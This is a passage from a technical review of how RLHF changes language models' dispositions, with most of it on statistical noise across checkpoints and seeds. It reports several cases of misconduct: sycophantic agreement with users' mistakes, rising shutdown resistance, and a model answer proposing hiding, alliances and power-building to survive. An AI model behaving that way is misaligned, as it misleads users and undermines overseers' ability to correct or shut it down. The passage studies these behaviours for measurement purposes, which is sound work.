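The 52B model's percentage is higher at every later checkpoint than in the base model, but the three later checkpoints show no trend. The 22B model's percentage decreases, and the average of the two models is 84% at both ends. Differences this small could also be checkpoint noise or run-to-run variation. One commenter put the change over 1,000 steps in the real chart at less than five percentage points.

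The chart therefore supports the claim that RLHF failed to remove the sycophancy already marked in the large base models of 2022, but not the stronger claim that RLHF increased it. There could still have been a real increase that the matching rate missed, even though the line is flat near the top of the scale. If RLHF raised the probability of the agreeing answer on an item from 0.70 to 0.95, the item would count as a match both times, although the model would agree more often when sampled.

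### Sycophancy during the training of Claude 2

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tracked three forms of sycophancy through the RL run that produced Anthropic's Claude 2. They used written answers rather than a choice between two letters.

- Feedback sycophancy is the difference in how favourably the model comments on an argument when the user claims to like it and when the user claims to dislike it.
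- Mimicry sycophancy is how often the model repeats a user's mistake, here the attribution of a famous poem to the wrong poet, without correcting it.
- Answer sycophancy is the change in accuracy on factual questions when the user suggests an answer.

The group reported that feedback and mimicry sycophancy increased as RL continued, but reported no such rise for answer sycophancy. A reader of the chart estimated that the feedback measure rose from about 20% to about 30%. These results come from a single run of a 2023 model, so the rises could include run-to-run variation. The model was already sycophantic before RL began, which the group attributed to pretraining and SFT. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) also found that some forms of sycophancy jump at the SFT stage in later open models.

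A second experiment used the same preference model for best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers to a prompt and the preference model picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means stronger optimisation without any change to the weights. The group drew up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness. Answer and mimicry sycophancy fell as n grew, although mimicry sycophancy had risen during RL against the same preference model.

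This contradiction suggests that "more optimisation" does not have a single effect. The two experiments began with different models, and RL also depends on the prompts used in training. The distances from the starting models, measured by KL divergence, may also differ. Choosing the best of 32 answers gives a KL of at most log 32 − 31/32, or about 2.5, while RL can reach a much higher KL. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that RL needs more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the methods are not equivalent even at equal KL.

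Sharma and colleagues found that the preference model scored a persuasive endorsement of a user's misconception higher than a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher in 45% of cases. A model trained against this preference model could get reward by agreeing or by explaining, depending on which kinds of answer it could already write.

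### When more optimisation raises a behaviour

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, turn that last point into an exact condition. They assume that training finds the best trade-off between reward and KL for each prompt. The best trade-off is a reweighted version of the starting model,

π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(β × r(y)) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward for answer y, β is the optimisation pressure, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. A larger β corresponds to a weaker KL penalty. Answers with high rewards gain probability at the expense of the rest, and no answer appears that the starting model could not have given.

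Now take any behaviour that an answer either shows or does not show, such as resisting shutdown. Let p₁ be the share of the starting model's answers that show it and p₀ the share that do not. Let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(β × r) in these two groups. The change in how often the model shows the behaviour is

p₁ × p₀ × (m₁ − m₀) / Z.

The behaviour therefore becomes more common exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. Under weak optimisation pressure, this depends on average rewards, so resistance to shutdown becomes more common if answers that resist earn more on average than answers that accept it, and rarer if they earn less. The product p₁ × p₀ limits the size of the change. It is 0.25 when the starting model is evenly divided and 0.02 when the model shows the behaviour in 2% of its answers, so optimisation can change little when the starting model almost always or almost never shows the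 behaviour.

Stronger pressure (a larger β) can reverse the direction in which a disposition shifts. Because the weighting is exponential, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh a low average. Suppose the starting model resists shutdown in half of its answers to a question. Every accepting answer gets a reward of 1. Of the resisting answers, 95% get 0, but 5% are unusually eloquent and get 4. The average reward for resisting is only 0.2, and at β = 0.5 the share of resisting answers falls from 50% to 44%. But at β = 1 the share rises to 58%, and at β = 2 to 95%.

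A curve can therefore fall and then rise even with one fixed reward and no noise, though noise may still be the more common reason for a bend in a real curve. A researcher who tests only for a monotonic trend could miss a large effect, and one who extrapolates from the first few hundred steps could get the sign wrong.

Shapira and colleagues derive a similar formula for best-of-n sampling, in which the rank of an answer's reward replaces the size of the reward. An answer is equally likely to be selected whether its reward is slightly or far higher than the others'. In RL, the size of the gap also matters. The two methods can therefore push a behaviour in opposite directions even with the same starting model and preference model, which may partly explain the conflicting mimicry results.

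The reward gap comes from labellers' comparisons of answers. In the simplest case, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when, across pairs of one agreeing and one correcting answer, the labellers' mean log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer are positive. The mean can be negative even if labellers usually prefer the agreeing answer in most pairs. If they prefer it 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, the mean log-odds are 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 2.94 = −0.11, so the learned reward favours correction on average.

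Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling then made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. A flat average over a whole question set may therefore hide an increase in sycophancy on some questions and a decrease on others.

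One model was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts after RL than the SFT model it came from, even though the reward gap favoured correction on most prompts. This is compatible with the formula, because a few large increases in sycophancy can outweigh many small decreases. It could also come from features of real training that the formula leaves out, since the formula assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation.

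The formula assumes that each prompt has its own optimum, which is a serious limitation for stated dispositions. Under this assumption, the change in a model's answers to a shutdown question depends only on the rewards for those answers. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on requests for travel advice can alter its answers about shutdown, even if no shutdown question appears in training. The side effects that Perez and colleagues reported may largely arise this way. The condition is a good guide to what RLHF would do if training included shutdown questions, but a weaker one if it didn't.

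Before training, a developer could sample the zero-step model's answers to the shutdown questions and score them with the preference model, which takes little compute. If the answers that resist shutdown scored higher than the others, the developer would have a specific reason to expect resistance to rise with training. If the two groups scored the same and resistance rose anyway, the cause would have to be carry-over from other prompts, or chance.

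The formula also shows how changing the reward would remove the effect. In the example with β = 2, subtracting about 1.5 from the reward of every resisting answer keeps the share of such answers at 50% without weakening the optimisation.

### The same number of steps with a different reward

Kundu and colleagues came close to testing this directly. Their three RL runs used the same 175B starting model, the same training prompts and 500 steps, but different preference models. The most informative comparison is between two runs whose preference models both learned from 97,706 human comparisons of helpfulness. One preference model also learned from 97,706 comparisons that an AI had judged by what is best for humanity, and the other from the same number judged by a conventional list of principles about harmful content.

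After the same number of steps, the two assistants answered questions about themselves differently. On the 2022 question sets, the model with the humanity principle scored significantly lower on power-seeking, survival instinct, wealth-seeking and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. The models hardly differed on other groups of questions, including corrigibility.

Written answers showed the same contrast. The researchers asked each model how it would protect something essential to its survival, generated 17 answers from each and reported the middle-ranked one. The conventionally trained model suggested hiding it, making alliances and building its own power. The model with the humanity principle said it would not deceive or harm anyone merely to survive, and would work with humans to weigh the risks.

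A habit of answering "No" probably doesn't explain the lower survival score. The two models trained on the humanity principle did tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no statements, but the survival questions offer longer answers to choose from. Differences between the runs other than the principle could also explain the score. The conventional preference model learned from harmlessness judgments that the researchers had confined to between 40% and 60%, which treated every comparison as nearly even. The judgments about humanity were all-or-nothing, which may have given that reward a stronger effect on training, so the two assistants may not have been at the same KL after 500 steps.

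The number of RLHF steps alone cannot explain the results. Both runs continued from a model trained for helpfulness, and in the 2022 grid more helpfulness training was associated with more avoidance of shutdown. With the humanity principle in the reward, however, hundreds of additional steps were associated with less interest in survival. A quarter of the prompts in these runs were about traits such as power-seeking and self-preservation, so the reward acted directly on answers about them. RLHF without such prompts might leave those answers unchanged or change them unpredictably.

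Which behaviours RLHF rewards also depends on what the preference model can detect. When Kundu and colleagues trained preference models of five sizes on the same comparisons about the good of humanity, only the 175B version reliably penalised the risky answers in the 2022 question sets. The 52B version was far less effective. If a developer trains a preference model of matching size for each assistant, training may penalise power-seeking in the largest assistants but not in the smaller ones. The difference would appear on a chart as an effect of model size, even at equal step counts and equal KL.

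## How much scores vary between checkpoints and between runs

A disposition score varies with the checkpoint, the run and the researcher's choice of questions. The error bar on a typical chart covers only the variation from the choice of questions.

| Source of variation | What differs on a repeat | How researchers estimate it | In an ordinary error bar? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question sampling | The questions | From the number of questions, or by resampling them | Yes |
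| Checkpoint noise | The step at which the developer saved the weights | Spread over nearby checkpoints of one run | No |
| Run-to-run variation | The random seed or data order | Spread over repeated runs | No |

### What an ordinary error bar covers

An ordinary error bar treats the model as fixed and the questions as a random sample from all the questions the researcher might have asked. For a matching rate s on N questions, the 95% interval is

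s ± 1.96 × √( s × (1 − s) / N ).

At a rate of 60% on 953 questions, the 95% margin of error is about ±3.1 percentage points. Bootstrapping is another way to estimate it. This means drawing 953 questions at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculating the score, thousands of times, to see how widely the scores spread.

When two checkpoints answer the same questions, only the questions they answer differently contribute to the difference in their scores. Suppose that between steps 250 and 500, a model switches to the matching answer on 40 of the 953 questions and away from it on 20. The score rises by 2.1 points, with a standard error of about 0.8, so the rise would be significant by a standard test. That result would correctly indicate that these two sets of weights differ on questions of this kind. But the score might have fallen back by step 550, or might not have risen at all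 in a run with another seed, and comparing only these two checkpoints can't rule out either possibility.

Which kinds of noise matter also depends on which models are compared. If a run's seed shifts the scores of all its later checkpoints by the same amount, the shift cancels when a researcher compares steps 250 and 500 of that run, and only checkpoint noise remains. The shift does not cancel when the researcher compares the base model with step 500, or a 22B assistant with a 52B one.

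When models write out their answers, scores also vary because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often models switched between refusing and complying with the same request. The average flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0, where word choice is least random, and 19.4% at temperature 1. "Seed" in that paper means the seed for sampling answers, not for training. Reading the probabilities of A and B directly, as in the 2022 procedure, avoids this variation.

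### Noise within a run

In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) defined four measures of noise in training to learn when small models are a reliable guide to large ones. The definitions apply to any score. Let U(t) be the score at checkpoint t, out of T checkpoints.

- Checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise is the standard deviation of the scores at the last n checkpoints of one run.
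- Seed noise compares runs that differ only in their random starting weights. The researcher averages the last n checkpoints of each run and takes the standard deviation of the averages.
- Data-order noise is the same calculation for runs that differ only in the order of the training text.
- Total variation is the average change between neighbouring checkpoints over a whole run, minus the part due to net improvement: (1/T) × Σ |U(t) − U(t−1)| − (1/T) × (U(T) − U(0)).

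If a score goes from 50 to 54, 51, 55 and 53, the four changes add up to 13 points, or 3.25 per checkpoint. The net gain is 3 points, or 0.75 per checkpoint, and subtracting this from 3.25 gives a total variation of 2.5. A steady climb from 50 to 53 would give zero, but a steady fall from 53 to 50 would give 1.5, because the formula is designed for scores that are supposed to improve. For a disposition, which can properly move either way, subtracting the absolute value of the net change would make more sense.

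Heineman and colleagues trained twenty models with a billion parameters each, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores were noisy over the final checkpoints also tended to vary more between starting weights (R² = 0.82), between data orders (0.86) and over the full course of training (0.95). A developer can measure checkpoint noise from a single run and use it as an indication of which benchmarks are noisy. But because the correlations are across benchmarks, they do not establish that checkpoint noise and noise from starting weights are equally large on any one benchmark.

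On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the scores of 1B models spanned 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 checkpoints. To compare noise across benchmarks, the group usually divides the standard deviation by the average score. By this measure, the smallest OLMo 2 model had noise of 0.005 on HellaSwag, in which a model picks the best continuation of a passage, and 0.024 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Noise on BoolQ fell to 0.006 in the 32B model.

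Of these benchmarks, BoolQ is the most similar to a set of yes-or-no disposition questions. If such a set scored 60% and had the same relative noise as BoolQ in the smallest model, its standard deviation would be 1.4 points. Two checkpoints with no lasting difference between them would then score within 4 points of each other about 95% of the time.

Adding questions may not reduce checkpoint noise much. Heineman and colleagues single out BoolQ as a benchmark with little question-sampling error but high checkpoint noise. They also used a language model to generate a benchmark of about 33,000 questions, and it had the highest checkpoint noise of the six benchmarks they compared at different sizes. A random sample of 300 questions from ARC Easy, the easier companion to ARC Challenge, had less checkpoint noise than the whole generated benchmark. Language models also wrote most of the questions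 used in disposition research, so those questions may have the same problem. However, the generated benchmark tested knowledge, and the cause of its noise may not carry over to dispositions.

Extra checkpoints are more useful. Averaging the scores of the final few checkpoints improved most of the group's predictions about larger models. Measuring the noise itself requires more checkpoints. Estimates from five were only rough, while estimates from 20 were usually within 20% of the figure from all 30 on 34 of 39 benchmarks and averages. This test was lenient because the 20 were drawn from the same 30.

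### Ten seeds and a measure of monotonicity

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed for the starting weights. They saved 21 checkpoints from each run and scored them all on 13 benchmarks.

To measure how steadily a score moved in one direction, they used Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of checkpoints and asks whether the later one scored higher. With C pairs in the expected order, D pairs in the reverse order and no ties,

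τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

τ is 1 if a score rises at every checkpoint, −1 if it falls at every checkpoint, and near zero if it has no consistent direction. It depends only on the order of the scores, not on how much they change. Twenty-one checkpoints make 210 pairs, so τ = 0.90 means that the later checkpoint has the higher score in about 200 of them.

The table gives some of Madaan and colleagues' results for ordinary accuracy, in percentage points. They found that the standard deviation across seeds was generally smaller than the half-width of a 95% interval. The table lists standard errors, which are those half-widths divided by 1.96, so that they can be compared directly with the standard deviations.

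| Benchmark | Average score | Chance | Seed standard deviation | Standard error from questions | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, answering by letter | 25.9 | 25 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 23.4 | 20 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 78.8 | 50 | 2.15 | 4.23 | 0.56 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 76.9 | 50 | 0.41 | 1.02 | 0.87 |
| MMLU, answering in words | 37.5 | 25 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.95 |
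| HellaSwag | 70.1 | 25 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.99 |

In the same units, the seed deviation was between 0.4 and 1.6 times the standard error, and exceeded it in five of the 14 rows of the full results. An error bar based on questions alone would therefore have been much too narrow for some benchmarks, even in these well-behaved runs.

Scores on MMLU and AGIEval were the least monotonic, as expected, because they were close to chance and a model that is guessing shows no trend. COPA scores were also unsteady, probably because the test has only 100 questions. A low τ can mean either that a score is flat or that it is rising but noisy. A low τ would be normal for the smaller base models of 2022, whose self-preservation scores clustered around 50%.

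MMLU's seed deviation was about one and a half times the standard error from questions. It could not have been larger than that standard error if each answer had varied from run to run independently of the others, so answers to different questions must have varied together. One possible reason is that the runs ended up biased towards different answer letters. In the other version of MMLU, the model compares the probabilities of the answers' wording instead of using letters. The seed deviation in that version was less than half as large, and τ was 0.95 rather than 0.09.

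A score based on probabilities was usually steadier than one that counts right answers. On COPA, which has two options per question like most disposition items, switching to probabilities raised τ from 0.56 to 0.90 and cut the seed deviation at the final checkpoint from about 2 percentage points to less than 0.1. The average also moved closer to 50%, but its distance from 50% shrank proportionally less than the seed deviation did. The probability score was about 46 seed deviations above 50%, compared with about 14 for the count of right answers. However, τ fell from 0.74 to 0.30 on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 0.37 to 0.29 on AGIEval. Still, the results favour average probability over the matching rate that Perez and colleagues used, at least for tracking small changes.

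### Runs that go wrong

A standard deviation is a poor summary if most runs agree and a few fail badly. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied such failures by adding 45 runs to an open family of base models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed changed the starting weights and which examples went into each training batch.

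A run counted as an outlier if its final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size on any of four benchmarks. Only two of the 50 runs qualified, seeds 3 and 4 at 410M, and these were also the only two with sudden spikes in training loss, the error that training reduces. Both were at the largest size, where they made up a fifth of the runs. Someone who had trained only one model per size, using seed 4, would have seen performance drop at 410M and might have blamed model size.

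The two runs' weight statistics diverged from those of the other runs well before their accuracy dropped. However, the group could not use this as an early warning, because reliably forecasting final performance required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

Runs with similar total scores can also give different answers to individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Between seeds, it settled at around 0.5. On two-option questions with evenly divided answers, a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer 75% of the time. Two base models could both score 50% on a survival set of 953 questions and still differ on about 238 of them. Knowing which questions one model answers by resisting shutdown may therefore be of little use in predicting the answers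 of another model from the same recipe.

Fine-tuning can be much less stable than pretraining. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) used SFT to teach a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek, training only small sets of added weights. Three runs that differed only in seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same 1,000 questions. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change to the data or recipe they had tested, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

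They describe the training variation as roughly twice the sampling error, which they put at ±3.4 points. That is true of the range of the three scores, which is 7.7 points. Their standard deviation is 4.4 points, which is 1.3 times the sampling error if ±3.4 is one standard error and 2.5 times if it is a 95% interval. With only three runs, the true standard deviation is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Two scores are near 76 and one is far below, which, as they note, looks more like an occasional failure than even scatter.

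Some behaviours hardly changed between the three seeds. Every run reasoned in Greek, and the typical length of the reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, but the share of replies without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. In one model, a new seed cut the share of true statements it correctly marked as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, with no change in how it handled the other statements. The model had become more likely to answer "Unknown". A disposition score could jump in the same way if a new seed changed the answer a model gives when its preference is weak.

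### What this implies for dispositions

These studies mostly measure capabilities, and mostly during pretraining, so applying their figures to stated dispositions under RLHF is an inference. There are reasons to expect dispositions to vary more. Training text pushes every run toward the correct answer to a capability question, but it may not push separate runs toward the same answer about shutdown, and RLHF may not either, particularly if its prompts never mention the subject. In RLHF, a model also learns from answers it generated itself, so a small early difference between runs can affect what each one learns next.

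The choice of figure changes the conclusion. Take two models that differ by 10 points, each from a single run. If the run-to-run standard deviation is 0.6 points, typical of Madaan and colleagues' pretraining runs, the gap is about twelve times the standard deviation of a difference between two runs, and chance is not a serious explanation. If it is 4.4 points, as in the Greek experiment, the gap is only 1.6 times that deviation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos give a formula for the number of runs needed per group to detect a difference Δ nine times out of ten, at the usual 5% significance level, with a run-to-run deviation of σ:

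n ≥ 2 × ( (1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ )².

With σ = 4.4, a 10-point difference needs five runs of each model, and a 3.2-point difference needs about 40.

The pretraining figure is more relevant to the gap of about 10 points between small and large base models on self-preservation, and this favours a real difference. However, *PolyPythias* found that scores on tests of gender bias, which like dispositions has no correct answer in the ordinary sense, varied widely between seeds. The paper suggests that this variation comes from unreliable tests, for example because they are short or badly written, rather than from real differences in bias.

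A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no measurements of how self-preservation or power-seeking scores vary across RLHF seeds or closely spaced RLHF checkpoints. The nearest evidence is on refusals, cognitive biases and political stances.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small assistants on each of two harmless instruction datasets. They repeated every run with five seeds, saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each checkpoint fulfilled rather than refused. In the most extreme case, two models trained with the same recipe but different seeds fulfilled 73% and 82% of the requests. The choice of requests cannot explain this gap, because every model received the same ones, but random sampling of the answers contributed to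 it.

Fine-tuning made the assistants substantially more compliant with every combination of model and data, though the size of the increase was less certain. Raising the temperature had a smaller, less robust effect. It made the Llama models more compliant on average, but the ranges for the two temperature settings overlapped so much that a researcher with one seed might have concluded the opposite. Fraser and colleagues also tested single models five times each without changing the weights, and found that results varied more for fine-tuned models than for the originals.

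Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, examined 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They ran SFT on two base models with three seeds each. The bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than factual knowledge did. When they swapped the two sets of training examples, the models' patterns of bias still resembled those of models from the same base more than those of models trained on the same examples.

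If dispositions behave similarly, pretraining could cause much of the chance variation in a grid like the 2022 one, perhaps including the corrigibility dip at 13B. Repeating only the RLHF would then make the result look more reliable than it was, because every repeat would start from the same unusual base model.

Only one of these studies follows something like a disposition through RLHF. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked Llama and Qwen models 550 questions on 11 contested topics at many points in their training. They sampled five answers to each question and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supporting the topic, opposing it or staying neutral. Most of the change in the models' stances came during SFT. In one Llama model, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, nearly all of it in the first 9% of SFT. That rise lasted, so a jump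 between two checkpoints is not always noise.

The subsequent RLHF changed the stances much less. After training on a popular set of comparisons, the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.05 on abortion, 0.11 on immigration and 0.20 on climate change, changes the group describes as minimal. The group's charts show 95% intervals, but the main text doesn't mention repeating the training with new seeds, so there is no direct way to tell how much of the spread from 0.05 to 0.20 is chance.

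An experiment by Bhatia and colleagues gives indirect evidence of how much runs vary. They ran RLHF on a Llama model twice from the same starting point, once with comparisons that favoured supportive answers and once with the preferences reversed. On immigration, the probability of support changed by 0.00 in the first run and by −0.02 in the second. The runs ended close together despite their opposite rewards, which would be unlikely if chance alone often moved the score by 5 or 10 points. But this is one topic in one small model, and the KL penalty kept both runs close to the starting model. When the group weakened the penalty, the stances moved further, and chance differences between runs may have grown too.

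## Testing for a trend with few checkpoints

Researchers often have only a handful of checkpoints from an RLHF run, so a score can rise at every one by chance and look like a clear trend. The probability of this depends on whether each checkpoint's error is new or carries over from the previous checkpoint. The scores and noise levels in the calculations below are invented unless a source is given.

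### How often chance produces a perfect order

Suppose a score has no trend and the chance error at each checkpoint is independent of the others. Six different scores can then come in 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 orders, all equally likely. Only one of these rises throughout, so the probability of a perfect rise is 1 in 720, and the probability of a perfect rise or fall is 1 in 360.

In a symmetric random walk, each checkpoint's score is the previous score plus a random change that is equally likely to be up or down. Six checkpoints have five changes between them. All five go up with probability 1/2⁵ = 1/32, and all five go down with the same probability, so a random walk gives a perfect rise or fall 1 time in 16.

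A real RLHF run probably lies somewhere between these two cases. Each update starts from the previous update's weights, so an accidental shift toward one kind of answer can persist. Other errors disappear by the next checkpoint, and a KL penalty makes the model drift less freely than a random walk would.

The Mann–Kendall test, a common formal check for a trend, compares Kendall's τ, the measure of monotonicity that Madaan and colleagues used, with the values that random ordering would produce. Six checkpoints give 15 pairs, and the result is significant at the 5% level only if at most one pair runs in the opposite direction to the rest. Scores that differ only by independent errors meet that condition in 12 of 720 cases (1.7%), but scores that follow a symmetric random walk meet it in 3 of 16 (19%).

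A longer series does not cure this. Romano and Tirlea (2024), in *Permutation Testing for Monotone Trend*, proved that the test can give too many false alarms even in large samples if neighbouring values are related. For a series with no long-run trend, the variance of the test's scaled statistic is

σ² = 4/9 + (8/3) × Σ Cov(V₁, V₁₊ₖ),

where V is a score's position in the overall distribution, rescaled to run from 1 for the lowest to −1 for the highest, and the sum runs over every gap k between checkpoints. The ordinary test uses only the 4/9. If the errors are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours that halves with each further checkpoint, the true variance is 2.9 times as large. A test at the 5% level then gives a false alarm about 25% of the time. Romano and Tirlea correct for this by dividing the statistic by a standard deviation that allows for the dependence,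 but estimating that quantity takes far more than six checkpoints.

They also construct a process that climbs one step at a time and occasionally drops back to the bottom. It has no long-run trend, but almost every short stretch of it rises without a drop. Six checkpoints from an RLHF run could be such a stretch.

Drift can also make two unrelated scores appear to confirm each other. A researcher might see survival and power-seeking scores rise together over a run and take the agreement as extra evidence. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, found that the standard deviation of Kendall's τ between two independent random walks stays near 0.33 however long the walks are. With 2,000 points, the conventional test treats any τ beyond ±0.029 as significant, so it nearly always gives a false positive, and false positives become more common as the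 walks get longer.

### A hundred question sets from one run

Suppose a researcher scores six checkpoints on 100 question sets, none of which has a real trend. If the errors are independent, the expected number of sets that rise at every step or fall at every step is 100/360, or about 0.3. If the scores follow random walks, it is 100/16, or about 6. Six such perfect trends would therefore be strong evidence that some are real if the errors are independent, but about what chance would produce if the scores follow random walks.

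The expected numbers stay the same even if the question sets are related, but the count becomes much less predictable. Because the same six checkpoints answer all 100 sets, a small shift toward "Yes" or toward the letter A can move dozens of scores at once. In the extreme case where every set moves together, 15 runs out of 16 would have no perfect trends and the other would have 100.

A less extreme case is ten groups of ten sets, where the sets in a group move together and the groups move independently. If the scores are random walks, at least 20 of the 100 sets will show a perfect trend in about 13% of runs. If all 100 sets were independent, this would happen in about three runs in a million. A long list of trends from one run can therefore come from just two or three groups that trended by chance.

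Statisticians call this mistake pseudoreplication, which *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) defines as counting dependent observations as if they were independent. The guide advises students to summarise each run with one number and then compare the runs. By that rule, the 88 checkpoints in Ganguli and colleagues' grid count as eight runs. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), which reports on one trained model per condition, acknowledges that this design rules out formal inference because successive training steps are not independent observations.

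Testing many sets also requires a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 100 sets, each needs a p-value below 0.0005. Six checkpoints in perfect order have a p-value of 2/720, or 0.0028, under the most favourable assumption, that the errors are independent, so no set could pass a test based on order alone. Passing would take seven checkpoints in perfect order under that assumption, or 13 if the scores are random walks.

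*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. At least one pair differed significantly in 19% of the simulations. This is lower than the 26% expected from independent tests because pairs that share a model tend to give false alarms together. The Bonferroni correction reduced the rate to 4%. The paper also compared six real models on 1,497 exam questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three did afterwards.

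Six checkpoints make 15 pairs, so a researcher who looks for the largest jump between any two is in effect running 15 tests. Fitting one slope to all six requires only one test. Neither fitting a slope nor correcting for multiple tests makes up for having only one training run.

### How large a rise six checkpoints can detect

With 1,000 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error from question sampling is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points. If checkpoint noise adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the total standard error is √(1.6² + 2.5²), or about 3.0 points.

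A researcher fits a straight line through six equally spaced checkpoints. If σ is the error of each score, the total rise from the first checkpoint to the last has a standard error of

5 × σ / √17.5,

where 5 is the number of intervals and 17.5 is the sum of the squared distances of the six checkpoints from their midpoint. With σ at 3.0, this comes to 3.5 points. The researcher has to estimate σ from how far the scores fall from the line, and six scores leave only four degrees of freedom for that. The 5% threshold is therefore 2.78 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, and the fitted line must rise by about 10 points.

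A fitted rise of 10 points is only just significant, so the test would detect a true rise of 10 points only about half the time. A true rise would have to be about 13 points for the test to detect it four times out of five.

Adding questions reduces only the sampling error.

| Questions | Sampling error | Checkpoint noise | Combined error | Rise needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 13.4 |
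| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 9.8 |
| 4,000 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 8.7 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8.3 |

Going from 1,000 questions to an unlimited number lowers the threshold by only 1.5 points. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found the same kind of limit in benchmarks where a language model grades the answers. Different judges favour different systems, and adding questions does not reduce the variance this causes. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended chat questions, two judges with 30 questions reached a moderate standard of reliability, as did one judge with 77. One judge could not reach a slightly higher standard with any number of questions. Checkpoints play the same role here as judges, because their noise can be averaged out only by scoring more of them.

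The standard advice on sample size leaves out checkpoint noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated that, under plausible assumptions, about 969 questions are enough to detect a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time. That is correct when comparing two fixed sets of weights. But if each model's score has 2.5 points of checkpoint noise, a lasting difference between the two training procedures would have to be about 10 points to have the same chance of detection, even with unlimited questions.

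Three of Miller's other results would change the sampling column of the table.

- Asking every checkpoint the same questions cancels part of the error. If answers at different checkpoints have a correlation of 0.8, the rise needed with 1,000 questions falls from 9.8 to 8.6 points.
- Questions that come in related groups carry less information than their number suggests. On three benchmarks, allowing for the groups made the standard error between 1.1 and 3 times as large. Doubling it has the same effect as cutting 1,000 questions to 250. Model-written questions with many near-duplicates could suffer in this way.
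- Rounding probabilities to yes or no adds variance. If the probabilities of the matching answer are spread evenly between 0 and 1, rounding them triples the variance between questions. The average probability would then have a sampling error of 0.9 points, against 1.6 for the matching rate.

### A joint model of size, dose and chance

Fitting a separate line to each run makes it hard to compare sizes. A joint model uses the whole grid at once. Let P be the probability that a checkpoint gives the matching answer to a question. Then

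log( P / (1 − P) ) = α + βs + γd + δsd + ρ(run) + κ(checkpoint) + θ(question).

The left side is the log-odds of the matching answer, which is 0 at 50% and 0.41 at 60%. The first four terms on the right describe effects that should recur if someone repeats the experiment.

- α is the log-odds for a typical base model on a typical question.
- s is the logarithm of model size relative to 6.4B, the middle of the seven sizes in the 2022 grid, so a tenfold increase in parameters adds 1 to s. β is the effect of that increase in base models.
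- d is the dose of RLHF, preferably measured by KL divergence, and γ is the effect of one unit of it on a 6.4B model.
- δ is the interaction between size and dose. If it is positive, the same dose adds more in larger models.

The remaining terms are random, and the fitting procedure estimates how much each one varies. ρ represents run-to-run variation, κ represents checkpoint noise, and θ represents differences between questions in how often models give the matching answer. A fuller version would multiply part of ρ by d to give each run its own slope, because RLHF cannot have changed anything at step zero.

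The question term improves precision but is easy to leave out. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a statistical model with a term for subject area but none for individual questions. Adding the question term cut the standard error of a comparison between two language models from 1.57 to 1.30 percentage points, because it accounts for all the models having answered the same questions. The run term, by contrast, usually widens the error bars. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) treats the training run as the unit of replication and its checkpoints as repeated measurements. It either gives each run its own random term or calculates standard errors clustered by run.

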